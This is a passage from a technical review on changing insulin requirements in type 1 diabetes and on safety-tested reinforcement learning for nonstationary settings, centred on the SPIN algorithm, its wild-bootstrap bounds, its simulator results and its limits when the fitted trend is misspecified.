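Exercise raises insulin sensitivity, often after a delay. *Diabetes Mellitus and Long-Distance Running* (2026), a systematic review, describes hypoglycaemia 6 to 28 hours after vigorous exercise. In an experiment described in *Protein Ingestion in Reducing the Risk of Late-Onset Post-Exercise Hypoglycemia*, a 70 kg person needed an extra 10 g of intravenous glucose to keep blood glucose normal between 7 and 11 hours after moderate late-afternoon exercise. In the mealtime example, 10 g of carbohydrate corresponds to 50 mg/dL, nearly the whole gap between 120 and 66. An evening run can therefore make the usual overnight dose dangerous, and the previous night's glucose record would not predict this.

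Illness can change insulin needs within a day. *Toward Detecting Infection Incidence in People With Type 1 Diabetes* examined five infections, during which patients took 23% to 57% more mealtime insulin than in the week before. Five cases are too few to establish how large the increase typically is, but an increase is consistent with the usual medical advice. *A Nutritional Approach to Optimizing Pump Therapy in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* recommends raising background insulin by about 10% to 50% during most acute illnesses, but cutting it by 20% to 50% during stomach illnesses with vomiting, because the patient may not absorb food. A forecast based only on whether the patient will fall ill could therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

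The evidence is mixed on whether a seasonal model could capture the menstrual cycle's effect on glucose control. *Menstrual Cycle, Glucose Control and Insulin Sensitivity in Type 1 Diabetes* (Gamarra and Trimboli, 2023) reviewed 14 studies with 4 to 124 patients each. Nine reported higher glucose or a higher risk of it in the luteal phase, roughly the two weeks before a period, and two found no change. Four reported lower insulin sensitivity in that phase, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Most of the studies were small, and they defined the phases differently. One study of four women found that patterns repeated from cycle to cycle in the same woman but differed between women. This suggests fitting a separate curve for each patient, which takes several months of data.

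Pregnancy brings larger changes. In type 1 diabetes, insulin needs rise by about 70% on average, according to *Determinants of Maternal Insulin Resistance during Pregnancy*. *Management of Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* reports that needs rise until week 9, fall until week 16, rise again until week 37 and usually fall after that. A line fitted to weeks 9 to 16 would slope downward just before the longest rise. The size of the late fall also varies between women. In the cohort of *Falling Third Trimester Insulin Requirements and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes*, needs fell by at least 15% in the third trimester in 36 of 146 people with type 1 diabetes.

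The years after diagnosis bring a lasting change in insulin needs. Royston, Ware and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, followed 48 newly diagnosed patients aged 10 to 16 who used an automated system. Their average daily dose was 27.2 units in the first three months, 54.0 a year later and 65.7 towards the end of the fourth year. A straight line through the first two figures would forecast about 124 units for the last period, nearly twice the actual dose. The early increase probably reflects patients losing their remaining insulin production more than a fall in sensitivity, but a fixed dosing rule would become outdated either way. Day-to-day variation stayed between 22% and 24%, which added a lot of noise to the slow trend.

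### Why performance has no simple curve

Even perfectly regular changes in the body can produce an awkward performance trend. Suppose the liver releases 2.4 mg/dL of glucose a minute. Each minute, the body removes 1% of the glucose present without insulin's help, and a constant insulin infusion removes another 1%. Glucose settles where release equals removal, at

2.4 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 120 mg/dL.

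If sensitivity rises by half, insulin removes 1.5% a minute and glucose settles at 2.4/0.025 = 96. If sensitivity falls by half, glucose settles at 2.4/0.015 = 160. Equal changes in sensitivity therefore lower glucose by 24 or raise it by 40. The drop is smaller because the body removes less glucose as the level falls. The linear mealtime model leaves out this protection.

If sensitivity follows a sine wave with this 50% swing over 28 days, and the reward is again minus the distance from 120, weekly measurements of performance are 0, −24, 0 and −40. Performance drops twice in each cycle, once when glucose is low and once when it is high. The best-fitting wave with a 28-day period gives −16, −8, −16 and −24. Its period is correct, but it predicts the best performance in the week when glucose is lowest, when actual performance is −24. Adding a 14-day wave makes the fit exact for these four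 values, but engineers who looked only at the hormonal cycle would have no reason to include one.

A realistic model has many such interactions. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues used a simulator that solves a system of non-linear differential equations for every minute of the day. They made inputs such as insulin sensitivity and the rate of glucose absorption oscillate between two known settings, but the exact performance trend of a policy was still unknown. They expect the same in real problems, where a fitted curve would at best roughly approximate the trend.

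Overlapping influences make the approximation worse. If a patient is 10% more sensitive in the evening, 20% more after exercise and 10% more in a particular week, and these effects multiply, the combined rise is 45%. The size of the evening effect then depends on the other two, so a sum of separate curves cannot describe the combined effect exactly. Illness also causes sudden changes in sensitivity that do not recur at regular intervals.

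Treatment may also cause some of the change. *Modeling ovarian hormone effects on glucose–insulin control in type 1 diabetes* (Albaladejo‐Carrasco, Furió‐Novejarque et al., 2026) describes a feedback loop in some women. Long exposure to high insulin levels stimulates the ovaries to produce androgens. These lower insulin sensitivity, which raises the dose the patient needs. Two dosing policies could therefore leave the same patient with different insulin sensitivity a year later, which would violate the assumption that change is exogenous.

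### How automated insulin delivery adapts

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. It handles changes in the patient's physiology mainly through feedback. The Cambridge system that Royston and colleagues studied uses model predictive control, which predicts glucose with a model of the body and chooses the insulin dose to match. The system revises the dose every 8 to 12 minutes, so it can respond to a change in insulin sensitivity without forecasting it days ahead.

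Feedback works well for small errors that the system detects early. After the 15% rise in sensitivity in the mealtime example, the patient has injected about 0.9 units too much. A pump that normally supplies one unit an hour in the background could offset this by pausing for just under an hour. But it cannot remove insulin already in the body, so a larger error, or one detected late, may still cause hypoglycaemia.

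The system also learns over longer periods. Clinicians start it with the patient's weight and total daily dose, and it then adapts to the daily total, the time of day and insulin delivery around meals. Users still request their own mealtime doses. Over the four years, background insulin rose from 41% to 61% of the total, which suggests the algorithm kept adapting as needs grew. Royston and colleagues think mealtime doses may have lagged because people did not update their carbohydrate ratios or requested doses less often.

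Performance declined even though the policy was adaptive. The share of time in the target range fell from 82% to 65%, and average glucose rose from about 126 to 164 mg/dL. The patients were losing their own insulin production and growing up during those years, so the decline does not show that the algorithm got worse.

A system that learns from recent doses risks giving too much insulin when a patient's needs drop suddenly. The Omnipod 5 system bases its background rate on the total daily dose under previous Pods, its disposable pumps, giving the most weight to the latest four or five. In a simplified example, suppose it took a plain average over five Pods and a patient's need fell from 60 units a day to 30. After one Pod at the new level, the average would still be 54 units a day.

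Childbirth causes a sudden drop in insulin needs. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that clinicians reset the Omnipod 5 at delivery for two patients and entered their pre-pregnancy settings. Neither had hypoglycaemia afterwards. Two cases cannot establish that the procedure is safe in general, but the reasoning is sound because the clinicians knew the drop was coming and the system's dose history did not contain that information.

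When a patient is ill, it may be unclear whether an infection or a blocked pump is causing high glucose and ketones, which are acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. If the pump is blocked, an algorithm that orders more insulin achieves nothing, because the insulin does not reach the patient. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* therefore advises giving a dose by pen or syringe and changing the pump site in either case.

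### What reinforcement learning studies have tested

Recent reinforcement learning studies have mostly used simulated patients. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an adviser for people who inject insulin several times a day and measure their own glucose. *Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) trains an agent to adjust 27 settings of an existing type of controller at every step. The controller handled changes in the size and timing of meals better, but this is a different problem from a change in how the body responds to insulin.

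*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing changes in physiology. Its method, PAINT, learns a policy from past records that a patient has labelled to show which outcomes they prefer, and restricts that policy to a safe strategy. In simulation, PAINT still performed well when the patient's physiology varied and when some of the labels were wrong.

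The strength of such evidence depends on which changes the simulator includes. US regulators have recognized the standard simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, for testing insulin algorithms. However, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at any time of day. The 2017 version added variation within the day. Albaladejo‐Carrasco and colleagues note that the simulator still omits the effects of the menstrual cycle.

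Researchers often add variation themselves. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* made sensitivity follow a 24-hour sine wave of plus or minus 30%, a rhythm far more regular than a real patient's. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* ran a more demanding test on 111 virtual patients over several months, with unannounced illnesses of up to five days. But its ordinary day-to-day variation in sensitivity was small, spread uniformly within 5% of the normal value, which is a standard deviation of about 3%. Ruan and colleagues measured 17% variation in real patients' daily insulin. Food explains part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

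Learning-based insulin dosing has also been tested in people, mainly those with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin but usually still make some. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in these patients. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites a randomized trial of learning-based mealtime doses, also in type 2 diabetes. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* ranks adults with type 2 diabetes as the group whose insulin needs vary most from day to day, which makes them a hard test in that respect. But their remaining insulin production can partly make up for a dose that is too low, so success with them is weak evidence that a method would work in type 1 diabetes.

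## A safety test based on forecast performance

A safety decision depends on both the point forecast of a policy's performance and how far off that forecast could be. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 led to a test that accounts for both. The first predicted the performance of a policy chosen in advance, and the second searched for a policy with good predicted performance. The third introduced SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), which added a statistical test to decide whether to deploy such a policy.

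### Forecasting orders on company websites

Practitioners in digital marketing were increasingly worried that standard off-policy estimates were invalid because their customers' behaviour kept changing. To see how serious the problem was, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues examined three years of data from the website of one of Adobe's customers (*Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, 2017). They measured orders per visit, since a click that leads to no sale is worth little to the company. The first 500 days differed significantly from the next 500 (p < 0.005). Orders per visit rose substantially over time, so an average of all past data would have been too low a forecast.

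To address this, they estimated the policy's performance in each past episode and treated the estimates as an ordinary time series. They then used ARIMA, a standard family of models that predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. The table compares ARIMA's typical error (root mean squared error) with that of the usual method, which averages all past estimates.

| Data | ARIMA forecast | Average of the past |
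|---|---|---|
| Simulated car with a weakening engine | 17.2 | 68.2 |
| Company 1, strong change | 0.00334 | 0.00681 |
| Company 2, mild change | 0.000248 | 0.000290 |
| Company 3, little change | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting helped most where performance changed most and did no harm where performance was nearly constant. The true performance of a real website is unknown, so Thomas and colleagues compared each forecast with the next noisy estimate. Even a perfect forecast would have shown some error by this measure, but the noise affects both methods about equally.

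However, the rival method averaged over three years, which made it slow to respond to change. An average over the most recent month would have been a harder test. The results are good evidence that old data can mislead, but weaker evidence that ARIMA is the right way to forecast. The forecasts were also for only one step ahead, and the paper included no method for finding better policies and no test for deciding whether to deploy one.

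### Searching for a policy with a good forecast

Prognosticator, the curve-fitting method of Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, added a search for policies with higher forecast performance. It calculates how a small change to the policy would alter the forecast, adjusts the policy to raise the forecast, and repeats. Because the forecast is a weighted sum of estimates of past performance, its gradient is the sum of their gradients with the same weights.

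The two-item website shows what this changes. Let q be the probability of showing item B. Item A's click rate is always 0.3, and B's falls from 0.7 in month 1 to 0.3 in month 5. Raising q by a small amount would therefore have improved performance by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 times that amount in the five months. A plain average of these gradients is +0.2, so a method that assumes stationarity would show B more often. With the straight-line weights for month 6, the gradient is

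(−0.4 × 0.4) + (−0.1 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.10,

so Prognosticator would show B less often.

If the search drove q to zero, the website would stop collecting data on B and could not detect whether B had become popular again. Later importance-sampling estimates for policies that show B would also become very noisy. Prognosticator therefore adds a bonus for policies that keep some randomness. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues found the method particularly sensitive to the size of this bonus. Too large a bonus kept the policy from adapting quickly, while too small a one let it become almost deterministic.

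The experiments compared Prognosticator with two other methods on a simulated recommender with five items, a task with a moving goal, and a diabetes simulator. One of the other methods adjusted its policy using only the latest data, and the other gave all past data equal weight. In the recommender, all three did about equally well when nothing changed, but the other two fell behind Prognosticator as the environment changed faster. In the diabetes simulator, where the dose can take any value and importance ratios are especially noisy, the basic version of Prognosticator did no better than the method that weighted all past data equally. A second version did best by giving more weight to episodes whose logged actions the new policy would probably have taken, which adds some bias but reduces the noise.

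These results show each algorithm at its best out of 2,000 hyperparameter settings (choices a user makes before training, such as the learning rate). A user who can't try 2,000 settings on a real patient should expect worse results. Prognosticator also deploys whatever policy its search finds, so a forecast that is too high by chance can lead directly to a safety violation.

### How SPIN decides on an update

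SPIN, by Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, puts a safety test between the search and deployment. It follows the template of Seldonian algorithms, which let the user set the largest acceptable probability of an undesirable result and return a new solution only if it passes a test at that level. SPIN repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for δ episodes and record the states, the actions and their probabilities, and the rewards.
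2. Add some of the new episodes to a training log and the rest to a test log.
3. Using only the training log, search for a candidate policy.
4. For each episode in the test log, estimate by importance sampling what the candidate and the baseline would have earned.
5. Fit a trend to each series, forecast both policies' performance, and calculate how uncertain the forecasts are.
6. Deploy the candidate if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the baseline. Otherwise, run the baseline.

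The search and the test use separate logs because a search through many policies tends to find one that looks good in its data by luck. Suppose 100 candidates are all worse than the baseline, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck. If these chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one candidate passes. Testing only the search's winner, on fresh data, brings the chance of passing a bad policy back to 2.5%.

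*SNPL* (2025), a method for improving a policy on several objectives at once, handles this problem differently. It narrows the set of candidates in a way that depends little on the details of the data, then corrects the confidence bounds for the remaining dependence. It too returns the baseline if no candidate passes.

SPIN searches for the policy with the highest lower bound, even if another policy has a higher forecast. A candidate with a forecast of 0.50 and a lower bound of 0.44 is preferable to one with a forecast of 0.55 and a lower bound of 0.35, because the first is more likely to pass the test.

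The final comparison uses two bounds, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong if the overall target is α = 5%. The candidate is deployed only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, so if both bounds hold, its true performance is also above the baseline's. A worse policy can therefore be deployed only if at least one bound fails, which has a probability of at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

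This limit applies to each decision separately. If a company makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. SPIN's decisions aren't fully independent, because it reuses old test data in later tests. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues accept the resulting error because using only new data would leave each test with very few episodes.

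When δ is greater than 1, SPIN compares average performance over the next δ episodes. In the website example, the candidate would average 0.34 over months 3 to 6 and the baseline 0.31, so the candidate could pass even though it does worse in month 6. A short δ reduces this problem because SPIN tests again sooner, and in the published pseudocode it returns to the original baseline if a test fails.

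### The wild bootstrap by hand

To calculate a bound, SPIN must estimate how much its forecast would vary if history were repeated. Only one history exists, so the method creates artificial ones with the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics. It keeps the fitted trend, randomly flips the signs of the residuals (the gaps between the estimates and the trend), and fits a new trend to the result.

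Suppose importance sampling gives the following estimates for a candidate, and the basis is a straight line. The last column is an artificial history in which only the first month's residual has changed sign.

| Month | Estimate | Fitted line | Residual | Artificial history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | +0.03 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
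| 4 | 0.43 | 0.42 | +0.01 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | +0.01 | 0.47 |

The line forecasts 0.50 for month 6. The standard error ŝ is 0.0161, found by multiplying each residual by its month's forecasting weight (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root.

A line fitted to the artificial history gives a forecast of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.0060. This forecast is (0.524 − 0.500)/0.0060 = 3.99 standard errors above the original forecast. This ratio is the pseudo t-statistic, written t\*. Five months have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, and t\* ranges from −3.99 to 3.99 across them. For longer logs, SPIN uses a random sample of sign patterns (500 in the published experiments).

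The lower bound should cut off the most extreme 2.5% of cases. One pattern in 32 is already 3.1%, so five months are slightly too few, and the best available choice is the largest value, 3.99. The candidate's lower bound is then

0.50 − 3.99 × 0.0161 = 0.436.

A quicker method takes the lower bound directly from the artificial forecasts, which range from 0.468 to 0.532. The resulting bound of 0.468 is probably too optimistic, because a line fitted to only five points follows some of their noise, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. Dividing by each history's own standard error helps correct for this but takes more computation, so SPIN uses the quicker method at each step of the search and the more accurate one in the safety test.

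Suppose the baseline's estimates are 0.455, 0.415, 0.410, 0.415 and 0.405. Its line falls by one point a month and forecasts 0.39. The residuals have the same pattern as the candidate's but are half as large, so the values of t\* are the same and the upper bound is 0.39 + 3.99 × 0.0080 = 0.422. The candidate passes because its lower bound, 0.436, is above 0.422. If all the candidate's estimates had been two points lower, its lower bound would have been 0.416 and it would have failed, even though its forecast would still have been nine points higher than the baseline's.

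The wild bootstrap keeps each residual in its own month, which suits these data because the amount of noise can differ greatly between episodes, for example when different policies collected the data. The common alternative of shuffling residuals between months assumes equal noise throughout, and resampling blocks of consecutive months assumes that the series is stationary. A standard t-test works for short series only if the noise is normally distributed and equally large throughout, which importance sampling makes unlikely.

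### One interval instead of two

In the example, the candidate's forecast must exceed the baseline's by at least 0.096 to pass. Part of this margin is unnecessary. Both series were high in month 1 and low in month 2, perhaps because the same events affected both policies. Such shared disturbances do not change which policy is better.

A test could instead subtract the baseline's estimate from the candidate's in each month and build one interval for the difference. The forecast difference is 0.11, and its residuals are half as large as the candidate's. Even with the same multiplier of 3.99, the lower bound on the difference is 0.11 − 0.032 = 0.078, so a forecast difference of little more than 0.03 would pass. This test would have less of an advantage if the two series did not move together.

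*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses an interval of this kind for language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N answers and returns the one that scores highest. The method chooses N above 1 only if the lower bound on its improvement over N = 1 is positive. The bounds hold for all tested values of N at once, so testing many values does not raise the risk of choosing one that only looked better by chance. Applying this to SPIN would mean forecasting the monthly differences, which follow a fixed trend whenever both policies do.

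### The coverage theorem

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues proved that the wild-bootstrap interval has the right coverage in the limit. If ρ̂ is the forecast for policy π in episode k + δ, then as the number of logged episodes k grows without bound,

Pr( ρ̂ − ŝt\*₁₋α⁄₂ ≤ ρ(π, k + δ) ≤ ρ̂ − ŝt\*α⁄₂ ) → 1 − α.

The subscripts on t\* are percentiles. With α = 0.05, for example, t\*₁₋α⁄₂ is the value that 97.5% of the artificial histories fall below.

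The theorem has four conditions:

- The policy's performance follows the fixed trend, with independent noise.
- The policies that collected the data gave every action in every state a probability above some fixed minimum.
- The logged episodes are independent of one another.
- The basis is a Fourier basis.

The first condition makes the forecast correct on average, and the second keeps importance ratios from becoming arbitrarily large. The proof relies on an earlier result from econometrics, which shows that under such conditions the distribution of t\* approaches that of the true error divided by ŝ. That result was about regression coefficients, but it carries over to the forecast because a forecast is a weighted sum of those coefficients. The Fourier basis mainly simplifies the proof.

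The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, so it gives no guarantee for any particular log, however long. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how much data the method needs before it is safe, which the theorem does not specify. The amount depends partly on how unusual the candidate's actions are under the baseline. Suppose each visit to the website has three pages, and the candidate often shows B on all three. The baseline does so in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of visits, so a log of 100 visits has a 45% chance of containing no such visit. If these visits tend to go badly, a log without them makes the candidate look better than it is, and flipping the signs of residuals cannot supply the missing outcomes. The flips also make the artificial noise symmetric, while importance-sampling estimates often have a long tail on one side.

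SPIN's updates break the third condition because they make the episodes depend on one another. The theorem also covers only an interval for a single policy, not a long series of decisions that reuse the same test data. It supports the method's design, but experiments are needed to measure the violation rate in practice.

SPIN stretches a fixed number of waves over the whole period, which affects how the theorem's limit should be interpreted. More episodes help if they sample the same curve more densely, as when a website gets more visits in the same year. If they extend the data over more years instead, the waves may become too slow to follow a seasonal cycle.

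Long histories can cause similar problems for other estimators. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) observe in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* that existing methods for reusing old data can introduce so much bias that valid confidence intervals are impossible to obtain. They propose an estimator that combines old data with a regression model and draws on methods from survey sampling.

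### Tests in two simulators

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulated environments. In the first, a recommender chose among products whose rewards rose and fell in seasonal cycles. The baseline policy showed each product with probability proportional to its initial reward, as an expert might have set up the system. The second was the diabetes simulator described earlier, where each episode was a day in a patient's life. The baseline was a dosing rule with nearly optimal settings for the patient's initial physiology, like a doctor's first prescription.

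The environments changed at four speeds, from 0 (no change) to 3 (fastest). The target violation rate was at most 5%. The main comparison was with an earlier Seldonian algorithm that also uses a safety test but builds its intervals around average past performance, and so assumes stationarity.

The researchers ran each algorithm with 1,000 hyperparameter settings at each speed and averaged over all of them, because users usually can't find the best setting in advance. Some settings gave SPIN too few Fourier terms to follow the true trend. Each setting had ten trials in the recommender and one in the slower diabetes simulator.

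The table shows the rate of safety violations in the recommender, with the average performance gain over the baseline policy in brackets. The gains are on a normalized scale.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Test assuming stationarity | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
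| Forecasting without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

When the environment did not change, the stationary test gained more than SPIN and was equally safe. When it did change, SPIN had far fewer violations and more than twice the gain of the stationary test. Removing the safety test led to violations in nearly 40% of cases, and the gains were at best similar to SPIN's. Average gain is a poor guide to safety, since large improvements can offset frequent failures.

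SPIN's failure rate exceeded its 5% target at speeds 2 and 3. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues describe the rate as near the target, which is fair compared with the alternatives, but 6.6% is about a third above the target. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, because each figure averages 10,000 trials and, if the trials are independent, has a standard error of at most about 0.25 percentage points. More plausible causes are trends that the Fourier terms could not follow, short logs and repeated use of the test data, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

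The excess may be larger than it looks. The paper's text sets each of the two bounds at 2.5%, but its pseudocode passes 2.5% to a function that halves it again for each one-sided bound. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the intended limit was 2.5% in total, and SPIN exceeded it even at speed 1. Chandak (2022) repeats the pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*.

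The violation rate also counts a case as safe whenever SPIN keeps the baseline. If SPIN had deployed a new policy in only one case out of five, an overall rate of 6.6% would mean that a third of its deployed policies were worse than the baseline. A company deciding how far to trust an approved update would need the rate among deployed policies. The company would also use a single hyperparameter setting, whose violation rate could be well above or below the average.

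Another NeurIPS reviewer had asked which parts of SPIN mattered most, and the published paper includes several variants that help show this. The main version split each batch equally between the two logs. With only a quarter in the test log, violations at speeds 1 to 3 fell to 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%, and gains fell to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14. Less test data makes the intervals wider, so fewer candidates pass. Searching for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound made little difference, with violations of 4.9%, 6.3% and 7.1%, so most of the protection came from the safety test rather than the cautious search.

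The diabetes simulator was a harder test of the method's assumptions, since the patient's oscillating physiology produced an unknown trend that a Fourier curve could only approximate. SPIN still kept its violation rate near 5%, while the stationary test's rate exceeded that level. The two methods had similar gains because the stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN but also deployed policies that were worse than the baseline.

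The safety result for the diabetes experiment is less certain than the one for the recommender because the researchers had to estimate performance from observed returns, while the recommender simulator provides exact performance. For each episode, they averaged the returns of all newly deployed policies and compared the result with the baseline's average. This averaging can hide failures. If seven new policies beat the baseline by 2 and three fall short by 3, the average is 0.5 above the baseline, and the episode counts as having no violations.

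All the evidence for SPIN's safety comes from these two simulators. Both changed in regular cycles, which favours a method based on sines and cosines. Thomas and colleagues used real marketing data, but only to test forecasts. No one has yet shown how often SPIN would approve a harmful update on a live website or for a real patient.

### Why slow change was more dangerous

Assuming stationarity can do more harm when the environment changes slowly than when it changes quickly. In the recommender, the stationary test had the most violations at the slowest non-zero speed, 19.8%, compared with 11.9% at the fastest. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues explain that faster change made the performance estimates vary more, which widened the test's intervals. The test then kept the baseline more often instead of approving a candidate. When change was slow, the intervals stayed narrow but were centred on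 past performance.

Averaging over cycles can have the same effect. Suppose a candidate's lead over the baseline follows a sine wave between −0.10 and +0.10, starting at zero and rising. The log has 400 episodes, and each episode's estimate of the lead has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The candidate passes a stationary test at the 5% level if its average estimated lead is above 0.025.

| Length of one cycle | Average lead in the log | Likely decision | What happens next |
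|---|---|---|---|
| 80 episodes | 0.000 | Keep the baseline | No violation |
| 800 episodes | 0.064 | Deploy the candidate | The candidate is worse for the next 400 episodes |
| 8,000 episodes | 0.016 | Keep the baseline | No violation |

The 800-episode cycle is the most dangerous because the log covers exactly the half in which the candidate was better. Even if the website kept repeating the test with all the data so far, the candidate's average lead would typically stay high enough to pass until about episode 600, so the website would run the worse policy for around 200 episodes.

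With the 80-episode cycle, good and bad periods cancel out. The cycle also makes the estimates more variable, as in the explanation by Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, but it widens the interval by only about 3%. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the cycle would widen the interval by about 73%. How much their explanation matters in another application therefore depends on the size of the changes relative to the noise.

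The last row shows why the risk cannot keep growing as change slows. With an 8,000-episode cycle, the lead has barely changed by the end of the log. If the test still approved the candidate by chance, the candidate would remain better than the baseline until episode 4,000. In the experiments, too, the stationary test had no violations at speed 0. The risk must therefore peak somewhere above speed 0, but four speeds are too few to locate the peak. The risk depends on how long a cycle lasts compared with the log and with the time an approved policy stays in use.

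Violation rates also do not measure how much harm a violation causes. A policy that falls short by 0.001 counts as much as one that falls short by 0.1, and slow change often produces small shortfalls at first. The stationary test had its highest violation rate at speed 1, but its average gain there was 0.12, compared with 0.07 at the two faster speeds. The result is evidence that slow change can make an unsafe update look well supported, but it does not show that slow change does more damage overall.

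## What an approximate trend can and cannot guarantee

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues expect a fitted curve to match a real performance trend only roughly, but their coverage theorem requires an exact match. How much a rough match affects coverage depends on the curve, the logged data and the forecast horizon.

### How misfit enters a forecast

Suppose the best curve in the chosen family is never further than η from a policy's true performance, either in a logged episode or in the target episode. Then

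ρ(π, i) = φ(i)w + m(i), with |m(i)| ≤ η,

where m(i) is the misfit in episode i. Let hᵢ be the weight that the least-squares forecast gives to the estimate for episode i. If the past estimates are correct on average, the average forecast is

Σ hᵢ φ(i)w + Σ hᵢ m(i).

Least squares reproduces any curve in its own family exactly, so the first sum equals φ(k + δ)w. Subtracting the true performance leaves an average error of Σ hᵢ m(i) − m(k + δ), whose size is at most

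η (1 + Σ |hᵢ|).

When a straight line is fitted to ten episodes, the weights for a forecast of episode 11 rise steadily from −0.2 to 0.4. Their absolute values add up to 1.8, so the error can reach 2.8η. This happens when performance is η below the underlying line in the first three episodes, η above it from the fifth to the tenth, and η below it again in the eleventh, so that the trend turns down just after the log ends. Fitting a constant gives each episode a weight of 0.1, so the error is at most 2η.

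| Curve fitted to 10 episodes | Worst error, 1 episode ahead | Worst error, 10 episodes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0η | 2.0η |
| Straight line | 2.8η | 5.4η |
| Quadratic | 3.8η | 25.3η |

The constant looks best in the table, but its η is usually much larger. If performance rises by 0.01 per episode, a straight line fits perfectly, while the best constant is off by up to 0.05 over eleven episodes and up to 0.095 over twenty.

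A richer family of curves lowers η but can raise the multiplier. A quadratic has a smaller worst-case error than a straight line only if it lowers η by more than 27% for a forecast one episode ahead, or by more than 79% for one ten episodes ahead. The quadratic also amplifies noise more. If each past estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the forecast ten episodes ahead has a standard error of 0.16 with the line and 0.89 with the quadratic. The multiplier also rises with richer Fourier curves. For month 6 of the website's log, it is 2.6 with one half-frequency cosine and 3.2 with two.

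### Why more data do not help

Suppose a policy's click rate rises as 0.30 + 0.24x², where x runs from 0 at the start of the log to 1 at the target episode. The best straight line is off by at most 0.03, so η = 0.03. With a long log, least squares forecasts 0.50 for the target, but the true value is 0.54. This error of 0.04 is half the worst case of 0.08.

If the website gets more visits during the same period, the log contains more episodes. Each episode's estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows an ordinary 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast, and how often it contains the true value.

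| Episodes in the log | Half-width of the interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.118 | 90% |
| 400 | 0.059 | 73% |
| 1,600 | 0.029 | 24% |
| 6,400 | 0.015 | less than 0.1% |

As the log grows, the interval narrows around 0.50 and almost never contains 0.54. With this small misfit, coverage therefore approaches zero instead of the 95% it would approach under the theorem's assumptions.

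SPIN's wild bootstrap would not correct this misfit. The residuals around the line include it, but the bootstrap flips their signs at random as if they were noise. Here the misfit is so much smaller than the noise that it widens the interval by only about 0.2%. In a log with little noise, engineers could see the curvature and choose a better basis.

### Intervals that allow for misfit

Econometricians face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a policy from a model that is only roughly right. They use a bias-aware interval, which is wide enough to contain the truth even if the bias is as large as the researcher allows. Such an interval is "honest" if its coverage holds for every trend in a stated class. *Optimized Inference in Regression Kink Designs* (2021) makes clear that the researcher has to specify this class, which in that paper means setting a limit on smoothness.

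The simplest version, which *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses, adds the largest possible bias to the ordinary margin. With 400 episodes, the interval's half-width becomes 0.08 + 0.059 = 0.139.

This is slightly wider than necessary, because the bias can't push the forecast up and down at once. *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020) gives a narrower interval for estimates that are weighted sums:

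forecast ± s × cv(B/s).

Here s is the standard error, B is the largest possible bias, and cv(B/s) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean B/s and standard deviation 1. This percentile is 1.96 when B = 0 and close to B/s + 1.645 when B is large compared with s. In the example, the half-width is 0.180 with 100 episodes, 0.130 with 400 and 0.092 with 6,400. It never falls below 0.08, however long the log becomes.

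This floor results from requiring the confidence intervals to be honest. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) describes a "dead zone" of effects that such intervals have little power to detect, and recommends reporting its width alongside the interval. For a website, the dead zone would contain real improvements too small to distinguish from misfit.

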